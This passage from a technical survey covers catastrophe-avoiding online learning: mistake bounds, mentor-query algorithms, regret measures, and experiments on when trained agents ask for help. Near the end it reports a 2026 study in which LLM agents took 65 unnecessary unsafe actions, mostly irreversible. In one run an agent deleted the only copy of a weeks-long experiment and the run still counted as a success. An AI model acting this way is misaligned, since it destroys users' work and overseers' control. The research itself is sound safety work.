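| Exactly one valve is unsafe | constant | constant | 1 |
| Cut-offs on an interval | linear | constant | 1 |
| A special class with star number 2 | linear | between log log n and log n | 72 |
| Exactly one of infinitely many valves is safe | √T | about √n | 3,718 |
| Every labelling is possible | linear | linear | no useful limit |

For the logarithmic rate, the learner first enlarges its class with combined rules, each of which labels an input safe if any of its component rules does. Unless all the remaining rules in the enlarged class label everything unsafe, there is an input that at least 38% of them label safe. This fraction comes from recent progress on the union-closed sets conjecture, which puts it at one half. The learner tastes the input that the most rules label safe, so each mistake eliminates at least 38% of the remaining rules. With a star number of 2, a million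 inputs allow at most 10^12 different labellings, and 72 mistakes are enough to exhaust them. The learner stops tasting only when every remaining rule labels all the remaining inputs unsafe, so it makes no false negatives.

Devale and colleagues expected only three rates and spent a long time trying to prove a constant limit for every class with a finite star number, until the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro pointed them to an older construction that led to a counterexample. The special class in the table is based on it. The proved lower bound for that class is only 1.5 mistakes for a million inputs, compared with the limit of 72.

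Choosing the order helps much less when one input provides no information about the others, as with the single safe valve. The learner's algorithm for such classes discards every rule that labels only a few of the remaining inputs safe, then tries the input that the greatest number of surviving rules label safe. Once no rules survive, it refuses the remaining inputs. For a class of VC dimension 1 and a million inputs, this gives at most 3,718 false positives and 3,717 false negatives. An adversary who presents 1,000 valves with 1,000 copies of each can force about 666 mistakes on average from any learner.

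If the adversary must fix all the labels in advance, a simpler method makes at most about 2,000 mistakes on average. It tastes 1,000 of the million inputs at random and uses their labels to predict the rest. This lowers the limit on total mistakes, but if nearly all the inputs are unsafe, nearly all of those 1,000 tastings are false positives.

No ordering of the lorries helps a learner that must avoid even the first catastrophe. If the bridge might be too weak for the lightest lorry, the learner gets no useful information until it sends one across. To keep the chance of a collapse to 1%, it must turn back all million lorries with at least 99% probability, even if the bridge could have held every one. This follows from the same argument as for a single repeated input, though Devale and colleagues don't discuss this case.

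## Maximising the chance of never suffering a catastrophe

A learner that can find out what is safe only by trying it risks a catastrophe unless it refuses every input that might be unsafe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor instead. Its objective is to maximise the chance of never suffering a catastrophe, rather than to limit the number of errors.

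### A product of payoffs

On round t, the learner sees an input x_t and either picks an action y_t or queries the mentor and does what the mentor would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on that round, given that none has happened so far. The learner tries to maximise the product of all T payoffs.

By the chain rule of probability, this product equals the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. With three rounds, for example, it is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first, times the chance in the second given that the first went well, times the chance in the third given that the first two did. The rounds don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on what the earlier rounds revealed.

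For example, in the fleet with a possible software fault, the first trip has a payoff of 0.999999 and every trip after a safe first trip has a payoff of 1, so the product is 0.999999 no matter how many trips follow.

The learner never observes these payoffs. A driver who arrives safely knows there was no crash, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion. Close calls may hint at the risk, but Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner's only feedback is what the mentor does when asked.

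### Regret as a ratio of survival chances

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to analyse. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the learner's, with both products calculated on the inputs the learner meets. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then the mentor's chance times e^(−regret). If the mentor's chance is 98% and the learner's is 49%, the regret is ln 2, or about 0.69. A regret of 0.01 means the learner's chance is 99% of the mentor's.

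An action that is certain to cause a catastrophe has a payoff of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a learner that takes such an action has infinite regret. The mentor's payoffs must stay above some fixed positive number for the comparison between learner and mentor to be meaningful.

Sublinear regret is far too weak a target. A regret of √T is sublinear, but over 10,000 rounds it equals 100, and the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the mentor's multiplied by e^(−100). Even a constant regret of 1 leaves the learner with only 37% of the mentor's chance. To become as safe as the mentor, the learner needs subconstant regret, which means total regret goes to zero as the horizon grows.

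In their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues explain that total regret shrinks as the planned horizon T grows, not as rounds pass within a run. A learner can't undo the risks it has already taken, so if the mentor always picks the safest action, regret never falls during a run. A learner that expects a longer run therefore has to be more careful from the start. For example, if total regret is 1/√T, it is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million, so average regret per round must fall from one in a million to one in a billion.

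The change from sublinear to subconstant matters more than the change from a sum to a product. Plaut and colleagues also consider additive regret, which is the sum of the mentor's payoffs minus the sum of the learner's. They prove that if the mentor is at least as safe as the learner on every round, logarithmic regret is at least additive regret and at most additive regret divided by the learner's lowest payoff. If no payoff falls below 0.99, the two kinds of regret differ by at most about 1%.

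Additive and logarithmic regret diverge when a single action is very dangerous. If the agent takes an action with a payoff of 0.01 when the mentor's action has a payoff of 1, additive regret rises by 0.99 but logarithmic regret rises by 4.6. The later paper interprets additive regret as the total amount of irreversible damage. That interpretation suits a hospital, which continues to treat patients after a fatal error, better than it suits a single spacecraft.

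### Why the geometric mean is too lenient

In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) had already studied learners that multiply their payoffs. They use the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, because they are concerned with fairness. In a clinical trial where each round is a new patient, the average can be good even if the first few patients are harmed. If two patients have expected benefits of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5, the same as if both had 0.5, but the geometric mean is only 0.3.

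Nash regret is the mean reward of the best drug minus the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards. With k drugs and T patients, one algorithm keeps Nash regret to the order of √(k · ln T / T), within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

If the rewards are chances of avoiding catastrophe, however, taking the T-th root turns the risk of the whole run back into the risk of a typical round. Suppose a perfectly safe action exists, but the learner's choices each have a 0.9999 chance of avoiding catastrophe on a million rounds. The Nash regret is only 0.0001, yet the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is about 4 × 10^(−44). Ignoring constants, the bound for two drugs and a million rounds is 0.005, which would permit a risk per round 50 times higher. Plaut and colleagues observe that such a bound sends the average chance of catastrophe to zero, but not the total chance.

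Barman and colleagues considered taking logarithms too, and found two obstacles. Rewards close to zero have very large negative logarithms, and limiting the difference between logarithms limits only the ratio of the rewards, not the gap between them. The second obstacle doesn't apply when the aim is survival, because it makes sense to limit the ratio of two survival chances.

Nash regret also averages over the learner's random choices before it takes the geometric mean. Suppose one drug always works and another always kills. The learner flips a coin to choose the first patient's drug, then gives everyone else the good one. The first patient's expected reward is 0.5, and every other patient's is 1. Over a million rounds, the geometric mean is almost 1, even though the first patient dies in half the runs.

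Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, argues that this order is wrong for a trial that happens only once, and instead takes the geometric mean within each run before averaging over runs. In the coin-flip example, half the runs score 0 and the other half 1, so the regret is 0.5. Ghosh proves that if some drug may have a mean reward of zero, any learner with a positive chance of trying every drug can have regret that never goes to zero. The guarantees therefore require every drug's mean reward to be above some positive minimum.

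With that minimum in place, Ghosh's learner achieves nearly the same bound as before under the stricter measure. But that measure still takes the T-th root of the product of the payoffs, so one catastrophe in a long run barely lowers it. One round with a payoff of 0.01 among a million perfect ones lowers the geometric mean by about five millionths, but lowers the product by 99%.

### Learning from an unsafe mentor

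Regret compares the learner with the mentor, so a learner with low regret can still be unsafe if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe on every round, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 million rounds is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

If regret were the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, it would be at most 4 × 10^(−44) for any learner. Plaut and colleagues point out that this version becomes trivial whenever the mentor's chance goes to zero. Under their stricter, logarithmic version, a learner with twice the mentor's risk on every round has a regret of about 100. But a learner with zero regret only matches the mentor's chance, so it is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

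They argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that an application without one should perhaps be avoided. For a 99% chance of getting through 100 million rounds without a catastrophe, the mentor's average risk per round can be at most about one in 10 billion.

### When a safe mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose number of queries to a mentor is sublinear in T, an adversary can choose problems in which the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows. This holds even when the learner could avoid catastrophe with certainty by copying the mentor on every round.

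The adversary has to respect local generalization, the assumption that what the mentor does for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Here the extra risk from copying can be at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The inputs are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the adversary sets the payoffs as follows:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections.
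2. In each section, flip a coin to decide which action is safe there. That action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section.
3. Give the other action a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, and lower it at slope L towards the middle. It reaches 1 − L/(2f) at the midpoint and averages 1 − L/(4f).

The sloping payoffs satisfy local generalization because any input with a different safe action lies beyond the edge of the section. Copying that input's action carries a risk of L times the distance to the nearest edge, which is at most L times the distance to that input. Both actions are safe at every edge, so the adversary can flip a new coin to choose the safe action for each section. A query in one section therefore gives the learner no information about the others, and it can only guess in sections where it has never queried.

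Plaut and colleagues let the number of sections, f, grow faster than the number of queries but slower than T. They set it to about √(QT), where Q is the expected number of queries in the worst case. If there were fewer sections than queries, the learner could ask once in each and copy the answers. Wrong guesses would do too little harm if there were as many sections as rounds. About T/2 guesses would be wrong and each would add an average risk of L/(4T), for a total regret of L/8. With L = 1, the learner would still have an 88% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

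Suppose there are 100 million rounds, the learner makes 10,000 queries, and L = 1. The adversary uses a million sections, so each receives about 100 inputs. The queries cover at most 1% of the sections. In the rest, about half of the learner's 99 million choices are wrong. No action has a risk above one in 2 million, and the wrong choices have an average risk of one in 4 million. These risks add up to a regret of about 12.4, so the learner has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

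The table shows what happens to a learner that makes √T queries, again with L = 1.

| Rounds | Queries | Sections | Highest risk of any single action | Learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 32% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1 in 63,000 | 2.2% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 0.0004% |

As the run gets longer, the number of risks grows faster than each individual risk shrinks. In general, the regret is at least on the order of L · √(T/(Q + 1)), and the same bound holds for additive regret.

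These figures follow the informal estimate that Plaut and colleagues give alongside their theorem. The formal proof counts only inputs in the middle half of each section and allows wide margins for random variation, so for 100 million rounds it guarantees only that the learner's chance of never suffering a catastrophe is below about 46%. This upper bound also goes to zero as T grows.

Against 10,000 queries, the adversary does better with 20,000 sections than with a million. The learner can then ask in only half of the sections, and wrong guesses in the rest are 50 times as dangerous as before. By the same arithmetic, the regret is about 312. Even if the learner asks a million times, or on 1% of all rounds, an adversary with 2 million sections can hold it to roughly a 4% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Asking on a fixed share of rounds stops the regret from growing with T but doesn't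 bring it to zero.

### What makes the problem hard

The adversary in this proof doesn't choose the inputs, which are uniformly random, and never changes the payoffs during the run. The mentor is perfect, and similar inputs have similar risks. The problem is still hard because the mentor might be following any of a large number of policies. Any pattern of safe actions across the f sections is possible, so one input from each section can be labelled in every possible way, and the policy class has VC dimension f. Since f grows with T, no finite VC dimension covers all horizons.

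The learner does much better if it knows that the mentor follows a simple rule. If the mentor takes action 0 below some cut-off and action 1 above it, the learner can avoid every wrong action by asking only when an input falls where the cut-off might still lie. This takes fewer than 40 queries on average over 100 million rounds, whereas with arbitrary patterns the learner had almost no chance of avoiding a catastrophe even with 10,000 queries. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds for learnable classes more generally.

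The theorem is about the worst case, and few real tasks have a million neighbouring strips in which the safe action varies at random. But it shows that a good mentor and a sensible notion of similarity can't guarantee safety by themselves.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that a simple policy class can't guarantee avoiding catastrophe without local generalization, when any departure from the mentor's action can be fatal. In their construction, the mentor takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 everywhere else, and the class of such policies has VC dimension 2. The adversary places the interval in one of f sections, chosen at random.

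With a million sections and 10,000 queries, the learner has at most a 1% chance of querying the hidden section. If it doesn't, it can take action 0 everywhere it hasn't queried, but this is fatal as soon as an input lands in the hidden section, and about 100 inputs do over 100 million rounds. If it tries action 1 somewhere instead, it will almost certainly pick the wrong section, and the error is fatal at once. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore at most about 1%, even though it would learn the rule after very few mistakes if it could survive them.

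## Asking a mentor when an input is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for avoiding catastrophe that works when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension or, if the inputs are smooth, a finite VC dimension. Their learner queries the mentor on some rounds at random and whenever an input is too different from those it has already asked about. As the planned number of rounds grows, the share of rounds with a query and the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe both go to zero.

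### What local generalization requires

The method also relies on local generalization. To state it formally, let π(x) be the mentor's action on input x, and let μ_t(x, y) again be the payoff of action y on round t. Some number L must then satisfy, for all inputs x and x′ and every round t,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Both payoffs on the left are for input x, one from doing what the mentor would do there and the other from copying what the mentor did at x′. If L = 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying adds at most two percentage points of risk.

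Lipschitz continuity, a more familiar assumption, keeps the action fixed and varies the input. It requires |μ_t(x, y) − μ_t(x′, y)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every action y. If the mentor always picks the safest action, this implies local generalization with 2L in place of L:

1. The action π(x′) is nearly as safe at x as it is at x′. The difference is at most L times the distance.
2. At x′, no action is safer than π(x′), so π(x) is no safer there.
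3. The action π(x) is nearly as safe at x′ as it is at x, which adds L times the distance again.

The implication fails with a worse mentor. Suppose braking is always safe and accelerating is always fatal. These payoffs don't depend on the input, so they are Lipschitz continuous. But if the mentor brakes at one input and accelerates at a nearly identical one, copying the second action at the first input is fatal, and no L is large enough.

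Local generalization can also hold where Lipschitz continuity fails. Suppose a bridge holds any lorry up to 50 tonnes and collapses under anything heavier, so the payoff of crossing drops from 1 to 0. A cautious mentor turns back every lorry above 45 tonnes. Copying "cross" from a lorry the mentor let through causes a collapse only if the new lorry weighs more than 50 tonnes. The two lorries then differ by more than 5 tonnes, so L = 0.2 per tonne is enough. If the mentor instead lets lorries cross right up to 50 tonnes, no L works, so a mentor who leaves a safety margin is much safer to copy than one who judges the limit exactly.

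### Hedge with random queries

The learner runs a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each candidate policy a weight and follows a policy drawn at random in proportion to the weights. For two possible actions, inputs with n dimensions and a small number ε, it works like this:

1. Before the run, replace the policy class with a finite list of policies, called a cover, and give each the same weight.
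2. On each round, query the mentor with probability p = 1/√(εT). After such a query, lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.
3. If there was no random query, draw a policy according to the weights. Its action is the proposal.
4. Among the stored inputs, find the nearest one on which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is more than ε^(1/n) away, query the mentor, copy the answer and store it with the input.
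5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

For smooth inputs, the list must include, for each policy in the class, a policy that differs from it on at most a fraction ε of uniformly random inputs. If the class has VC dimension d, a list of (41/ε)^d policies is enough. If the class instead has Littlestone dimension d, a list of at most (eT/d)^d policies is enough to match every policy in the class exactly on any T inputs.

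Suppose the inputs are dial readings between 0 and 1, the actions are "run" and "stop", and the horizon T is a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which is 0.0001 here. The learner queries at random on 10% of rounds. On the others, it treats an input as familiar if it has a stored input within 0.0001 where the mentor chose the action the learner now proposes. If the learner proposes "run" at 0.61237 and the mentor chose "run" at 0.61230, the learner runs the machine. If the mentor chose "stop" at the only stored input nearby, the learner asks, even though it has seen an almost identical reading.

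The learner never observes a payoff, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which accidents are possible. The same run meets the bound for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization.

### Deviations times cost per deviation

A round is a deviation if the proposed action differs from the mentor's. The learner's extra risk is at most the number of deviations times the most risk a single deviation can add.

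The random queries limit the number of deviations. If the list contains N policies and one of them always matches the mentor, Hedge with random queries makes at most 2 · ln(N)/p² deviations on average, which equals 2εT · ln N. For smooth inputs, the best policy on the list may occasionally differ from the mentor, which adds a term of similar size that grows as the inputs become less smooth.

The familiarity check lets the learner act on its own only if the mentor took the same action on a stored input at most ε^(1/n) away. The learner may still choose a different action than the mentor would on the current input, but by local generalization, its payoff is at most L · ε^(1/n) below the mentor's.

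With the chosen ε, deviations grow like T^(1/(2n+1)), and each costs about T^(−2/(2n+1)). The total excess risk therefore shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)).

This argument adds up risks, but survival depends on the product of the payoffs. The bound still applies because the gap between the mentor's and learner's products is never larger than the gap between their sums, provided the mentor is at least as safe as the learner on every round. For example, if the mentor's payoff is 1 and the learner's is 0.9 on each of two rounds, the products differ by 0.19 and the sums by 0.2.

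Most mentor queries are random. There are pT = √(T/ε) of them on average, which grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Queries about unfamiliar inputs are harder to count because those inputs can lie close together, as with the two dial readings where the learner wrongly proposed "run". But every round with a wrong proposal counts as a deviation, and the number of deviations is already bounded. When the proposal was right, the new input must be more than ε^(1/n) away from every stored input with the same mentor action, and only about 1/ε such inputs fit into a region of fixed size.

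The table gives the results for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Deviations | Cost per deviation | Total excess risk | Mentor queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

In ten dimensions, the learner asks on most rounds and still gets almost no protection, because a region with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of inputs that are far apart. To limit its queries, the learner has to treat inputs as similar at a distance of 0.27, where copying may be quite dangerous. Bringing the total excess risk down to 1% would take 10^42 rounds, and the learner would still ask on one round in ten.

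### Constants and a later version

The constants matter even for a class of Littlestone dimension 1, where the proof allows about 2,960 deviations in a million rounds instead of 100. With L = 1, the limit on total excess risk is then about 30% rather than 1%, and lowering it to 1% takes a horizon of about 150 billion rounds.

In their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues replace Hedge with any learner that does well under full feedback. By a calculation similar to the one for random tasting, a learner that makes at most d mistakes with full feedback makes at most d/p deviations on average when it sees the mentor's action on only a share p of rounds.

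The designer can now choose the number of random queries and the familiarity distance separately. With the paper's choices, total excess risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) and queries grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). In one dimension (n = 1) with a million rounds, the learner makes about 32,000 random queries and uses a familiarity distance of 0.001. If d = 1 and L = 1, it makes at most 32 deviations on average, so its excess risk is at most 3.2%. It asks the mentor at most about 34,000 times, including queries about unfamiliar inputs, compared with about 123,000 for the earlier version.

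The later exponent for risk is slightly worse, so over enough rounds the earlier version gives a tighter upper bound on risk, although it needs more queries. In ten dimensions, neither version helps much. Ignoring constants, the later one allows an excess risk of 0.53 over a million rounds, with 534,000 queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole input space with live queries.

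Neither version is practical yet. For a class of VC dimension 5 and ε = 0.0001, the list may contain about 10^28 policies, and the learner has to update all their weights.

### Cut-offs and adversarial inputs

When an adversary chooses the inputs, the general method needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which rules out cut-offs on an interval. For one-dimensional inputs, the earlier paper gives a separate algorithm that handles these cut-offs. The learner divides the interval into buckets, asks the mentor once in each bucket that receives an input, and reuses the answer for later inputs there. After a bucket has been used for a fixed number of rounds, the learner splits it in half and asks again if an input lands in a half without an answer.

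Suppose the learner starts with 20,000 buckets, runs for a million rounds, and splits a bucket after 50 rounds. Copying can go wrong only in the bucket that contains the mentor's cut-off. An adversary who aims at that bucket causes at most 50 errors with a risk of L/20,000 each. After the split, the next 50 errors each have at most half that risk, and so on. The total excess risk is at most 50 · L · (1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + …) = 0.005L. The learner asks at most 100,000 times.

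The midpoint attack can therefore force as many deviations as before, but the deviations become less and less dangerous. This works for any one-dimensional policy that switches between actions a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner can achieve the same for every class of finite VC dimension.

### The number of catastrophes in an endless run

If a catastrophe doesn't end the run, the risks on all rounds add up to the expected number of catastrophes. The additive bound therefore limits how many more catastrophes the learner causes, on average, than the mentor would on the same inputs. If a mentor would cause an average of two deaths over a million patients and the bound on the excess is 0.01, the learner causes at most 2.01 on average.

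This guarantee covers a run of known length T, because the learner uses T to set its query rate and its familiarity distance. The later paper notes that a standard doubling trick removes the need to know T. The learner plans for a fixed number of rounds, then restarts with a plan for twice as many, doubling again at each later restart. Plaut and colleagues don't calculate the total over an endless run, but it follows from their bound.

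With the earlier version, each restart multiplies the limit on excess risk by r = 2^(−1/(2n+1)), so the total is at most the limit for the first period times 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). This factor is 4.8 for one dimension and 31 for ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a first period of a million rounds gives a lifetime total of 0.048 in one dimension and about 16 in ten. The logarithmic factors increase these totals but can't make them infinite, because the powers of r shrink faster than the logarithms grow.

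The expected number of catastrophes beyond the mentor's is thus finite even if the learner never stops. If the mentor is perfectly safe, then with probability 1 the learner causes only finitely many catastrophes. To bring the expected lifetime total down to 0.01 in one dimension, the first period must last about 114 million rounds, with the learner querying the mentor in about 4.5% of them. The mentor must also remain available forever, because the number of queries keeps growing even though the query rate falls towards zero.

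Restarting produces a finite total only because the bound falls as a power of the horizon. If it fell like 1/ln T, the periods would contribute amounts roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total would be infinite.

An ordinary regret bound is weaker still. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that buys answers from experts and can correct their predictable errors, such as those of a weather model that always forecasts too high. The learner's regret, which combines prediction errors and fees, grows like √T · ln(T + 1). That is a reasonable goal for weather forecasts, but it doesn't limit the number of errors over an endless run.

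Their learner can correct a biased expert because it sees the true outcome on every round. The learner that asks a mentor sees only what the mentor does, so it copies any consistent bias the mentor has.

### When similar inputs have very different risks

Without local generalization, a single deviation could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid deviating entirely. The risk from each of the 100 deviations in the one-dimensional example would no longer be limited to one in 10,000. The earlier case of a mentor who acts differently inside one hidden interval showed that the learner can't guarantee zero deviations with a sublinear number of queries, even for smooth inputs.

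More queries help only if the learner keeps making them at a constant rate. Suppose the adversary hides the interval in one of T/10 sections, so that each section receives about ten inputs. To avoid catastrophe with 99% probability, the learner has to ask in almost every new section until it finds the interval. On average, it finds the interval after asking in about half the sections, so it asks on roughly 5% of rounds, no matter how long the run is.

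Local generalization can fail because risk sometimes jumps between similar inputs. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only the size would break the assumption. They reply that a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The learner needs to know only the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant one it has stored, not the encoding itself.

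However, whoever builds the distance measure must already know that the risk jumps at 3 mm to place the two spots far apart, and the learner may need the mentor to teach it exactly that. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building one remains a major open problem.

If risk rises steeply without jumping, the assumption holds with a large L, but the guarantee weakens in proportion. To offset a tenfold increase in L, the earlier version needs a horizon 1,000 times longer in one dimension and 10^21 times longer in ten. In ordinary work, small differences between inputs can change the risk sharply. A misplaced decimal point can turn a safe dose into a fatal one, and two commands that delete a folder may differ only in the folder's name. An encoding that compares such inputs character by character would treat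 them as nearly identical.

### Whether trained agents ask at the right time

Experiments with trained agents show that a detector of unfamiliar inputs can easily miss the one feature that matters. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent tended to ignore it and keep running right. A second agent, trained on levels like those in the test, served as the mentor.

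The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking. Five of the methods asked when the agent was unsure which action to take. All five did better than never asking, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though this position was the difference from training.

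An anomaly detector beat the first five methods when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene, but only barely when it used the raw image. Asking at random also beat all five and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

To find out how much room for improvement remained, they then trained two policies for asking directly on the test levels, which would be unrealistic in practice. The policy given the full image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the representation didn't include the coin.

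In such a representation, two scenes that differ only in the coin are at distance zero. If they call for different actions, local generalization fails for every L, and a familiarity check cannot distinguish them. Missing a coin is harmless, so the experiment provides little evidence about rates of catastrophe, but an agent could overlook a pedestrian for the same reason.

Some of the same researchers followed this with a benchmark, YRC-Bench, in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark tests agents that never interact with the expert during training and must decide in new environments when to hand over control.

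Asking works better if a person can undo the damage. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that could get into states they couldn't leave by themselves, for example by pushing an object off a table. A classifier learned to recognise such states, so the robot could request a reset without anyone watching it. Training the classifier took few labels. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about 14 labels for a sequence of 10,000 states. On difficult manipulation tasks, the robots needed about 100 resets in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods.

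These robots learned from getting stuck, so a person had to be able to repair each irreversible state. The method doesn't prevent the first fall from the table, whereas a familiarity check is meant to make the agent ask its mentor before acting.

Agents built on language models now do long tasks in which they may cause irreversible damage. Several tests from 2026 measure whether they hold back in time. These include *DelegationBench* (2026), which covers when agents should ask before acting, and *AgentAbstain* (2026), which covers whether they refrain when they should not act.

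*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on irreversible actions. It analyses 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a weeks-long experiment. The run still counted as a success because the agent completed its assigned task.

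An audit found 65 unsafe actions across the runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. A simple keyword scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The count is uncertain because the two language models used as judges disagreed more about unsafe actions than about anything else.

The agents were also poor at noticing ordinary mistakes. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. When it did notice, an error message had usually alerted it. It caught the mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven. An irreversible deletion often produces no error message, and if one did appear, it would be too late to ask a mentor.

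Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether the agents would have asked a mentor, but their figures suggest which triggers for asking would fail. An agent that asked only when it recognised a risk would not have asked before about 63 of the 65 unsafe actions. Random queries, which did well in CoinRun, would do little better here. In the game, the mentor has many chances to steer the agent back towards the coin, but a deletion takes one step. If the agents had asked at random on 10% of steps, they would have asked just before about five of the 49 irreversible actions on average.

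## Environments in which an action can close off the future

An agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment's data changes every situation it faces afterwards. The mentor would have gone on to analyse the data, but the agent has an empty folder. The guarantees for learners that ask a mentor compare the learner with the mentor on the inputs the learner meets, and the mentor could do no better with an empty folder. This comparison therefore counts the deletion as a risk the agent took but leaves out the work lost because of it.

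Many results in reinforcement learning have a similar weakness. They divide the run into episodes, and Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that they either reset the agent after each episode or compare it only with an agent that made the same earlier mistakes. Under the second method, as under Hutter's lenient measure, an agent that falls into a trap in the third of 1,000 episodes has no regret in the remaining 997.

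In their first paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent can earn high reward in an environment with traps while asking for help on a shrinking share of rounds. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proved that it can. The mentor and the agent start from the same state and run separately for T rounds, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has a regret of nearly T.

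### From full feedback to high reward

A revised version of the paper divides the proof into three reductions. Each turns an algorithm with a guarantee for one problem into an algorithm with a guarantee for the next:

1. **Full feedback to queries.** Start with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and normally sees the answer on every round. Query the mentor at random on about k of the T rounds, and show the learner only those rounds. If its regret over k rounds is at most R(k), its regret over all T rounds is at most (T/k) · R(k).
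2. **Queries to avoiding catastrophe.** Add the familiarity check with a distance of ε. As before, the total excess risk is then at most L · ε times the expected number of deviations.
3. **Avoiding catastrophe to high reward.** Keep the algorithm as it is. If its total excess risk is at most R, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) · R.

The first reduction multiplies regret by up to T/k, so the original learner has to be very accurate. With 100,000 queries in a million rounds, a typical regret bound of √k would allow about 3,160 deviations. Plaut and colleagues note that such bounds are too weak for the last reduction. They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, which makes mistake bounds available. If that class has a Littlestone dimension of 1, the same number of queries allows at most 10 deviations on average.

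The familiarity check sometimes replaces the learner's proposal with the mentor's action. The agent therefore gives the learner a simulated history that contains the learner's own proposals and only the answers to its random queries, so the learner's original guarantee still applies.

### State-based and action-based regret

Plaut and colleagues' result on high reward relies on the algorithm's bound on excess risk, which holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization, including payoffs that have nothing to do with catastrophes. They agree that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough for high reward when several safe policies earn different amounts.

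Plaut and colleagues use this freedom to measure how far the agent drifts from the mentor:

1. For each round, choose any set of states, such as all locations inside a warehouse. Define the payoff of an action as the probability that it leads into that set.
2. The bound on excess risk now limits how much the agent's choices reduce these probabilities. Over the whole run, the reductions add up to at most R.
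3. If the agent and the mentor are already in different states, having both follow the mentor's policy for a round can't widen the gap between their distributions over states. Only the agent's departures from that policy can.
4. On any round, the agent's chance of being in a given set of states therefore differs from the mentor's by at most R.

The proof then splits regret into two parts. State-based regret is what the mentor's policy would earn in the mentor's states minus what it would earn in the agent's states. Action-based regret is what the mentor's policy would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent actually earns there. Both parts use only the immediate reward on each round.

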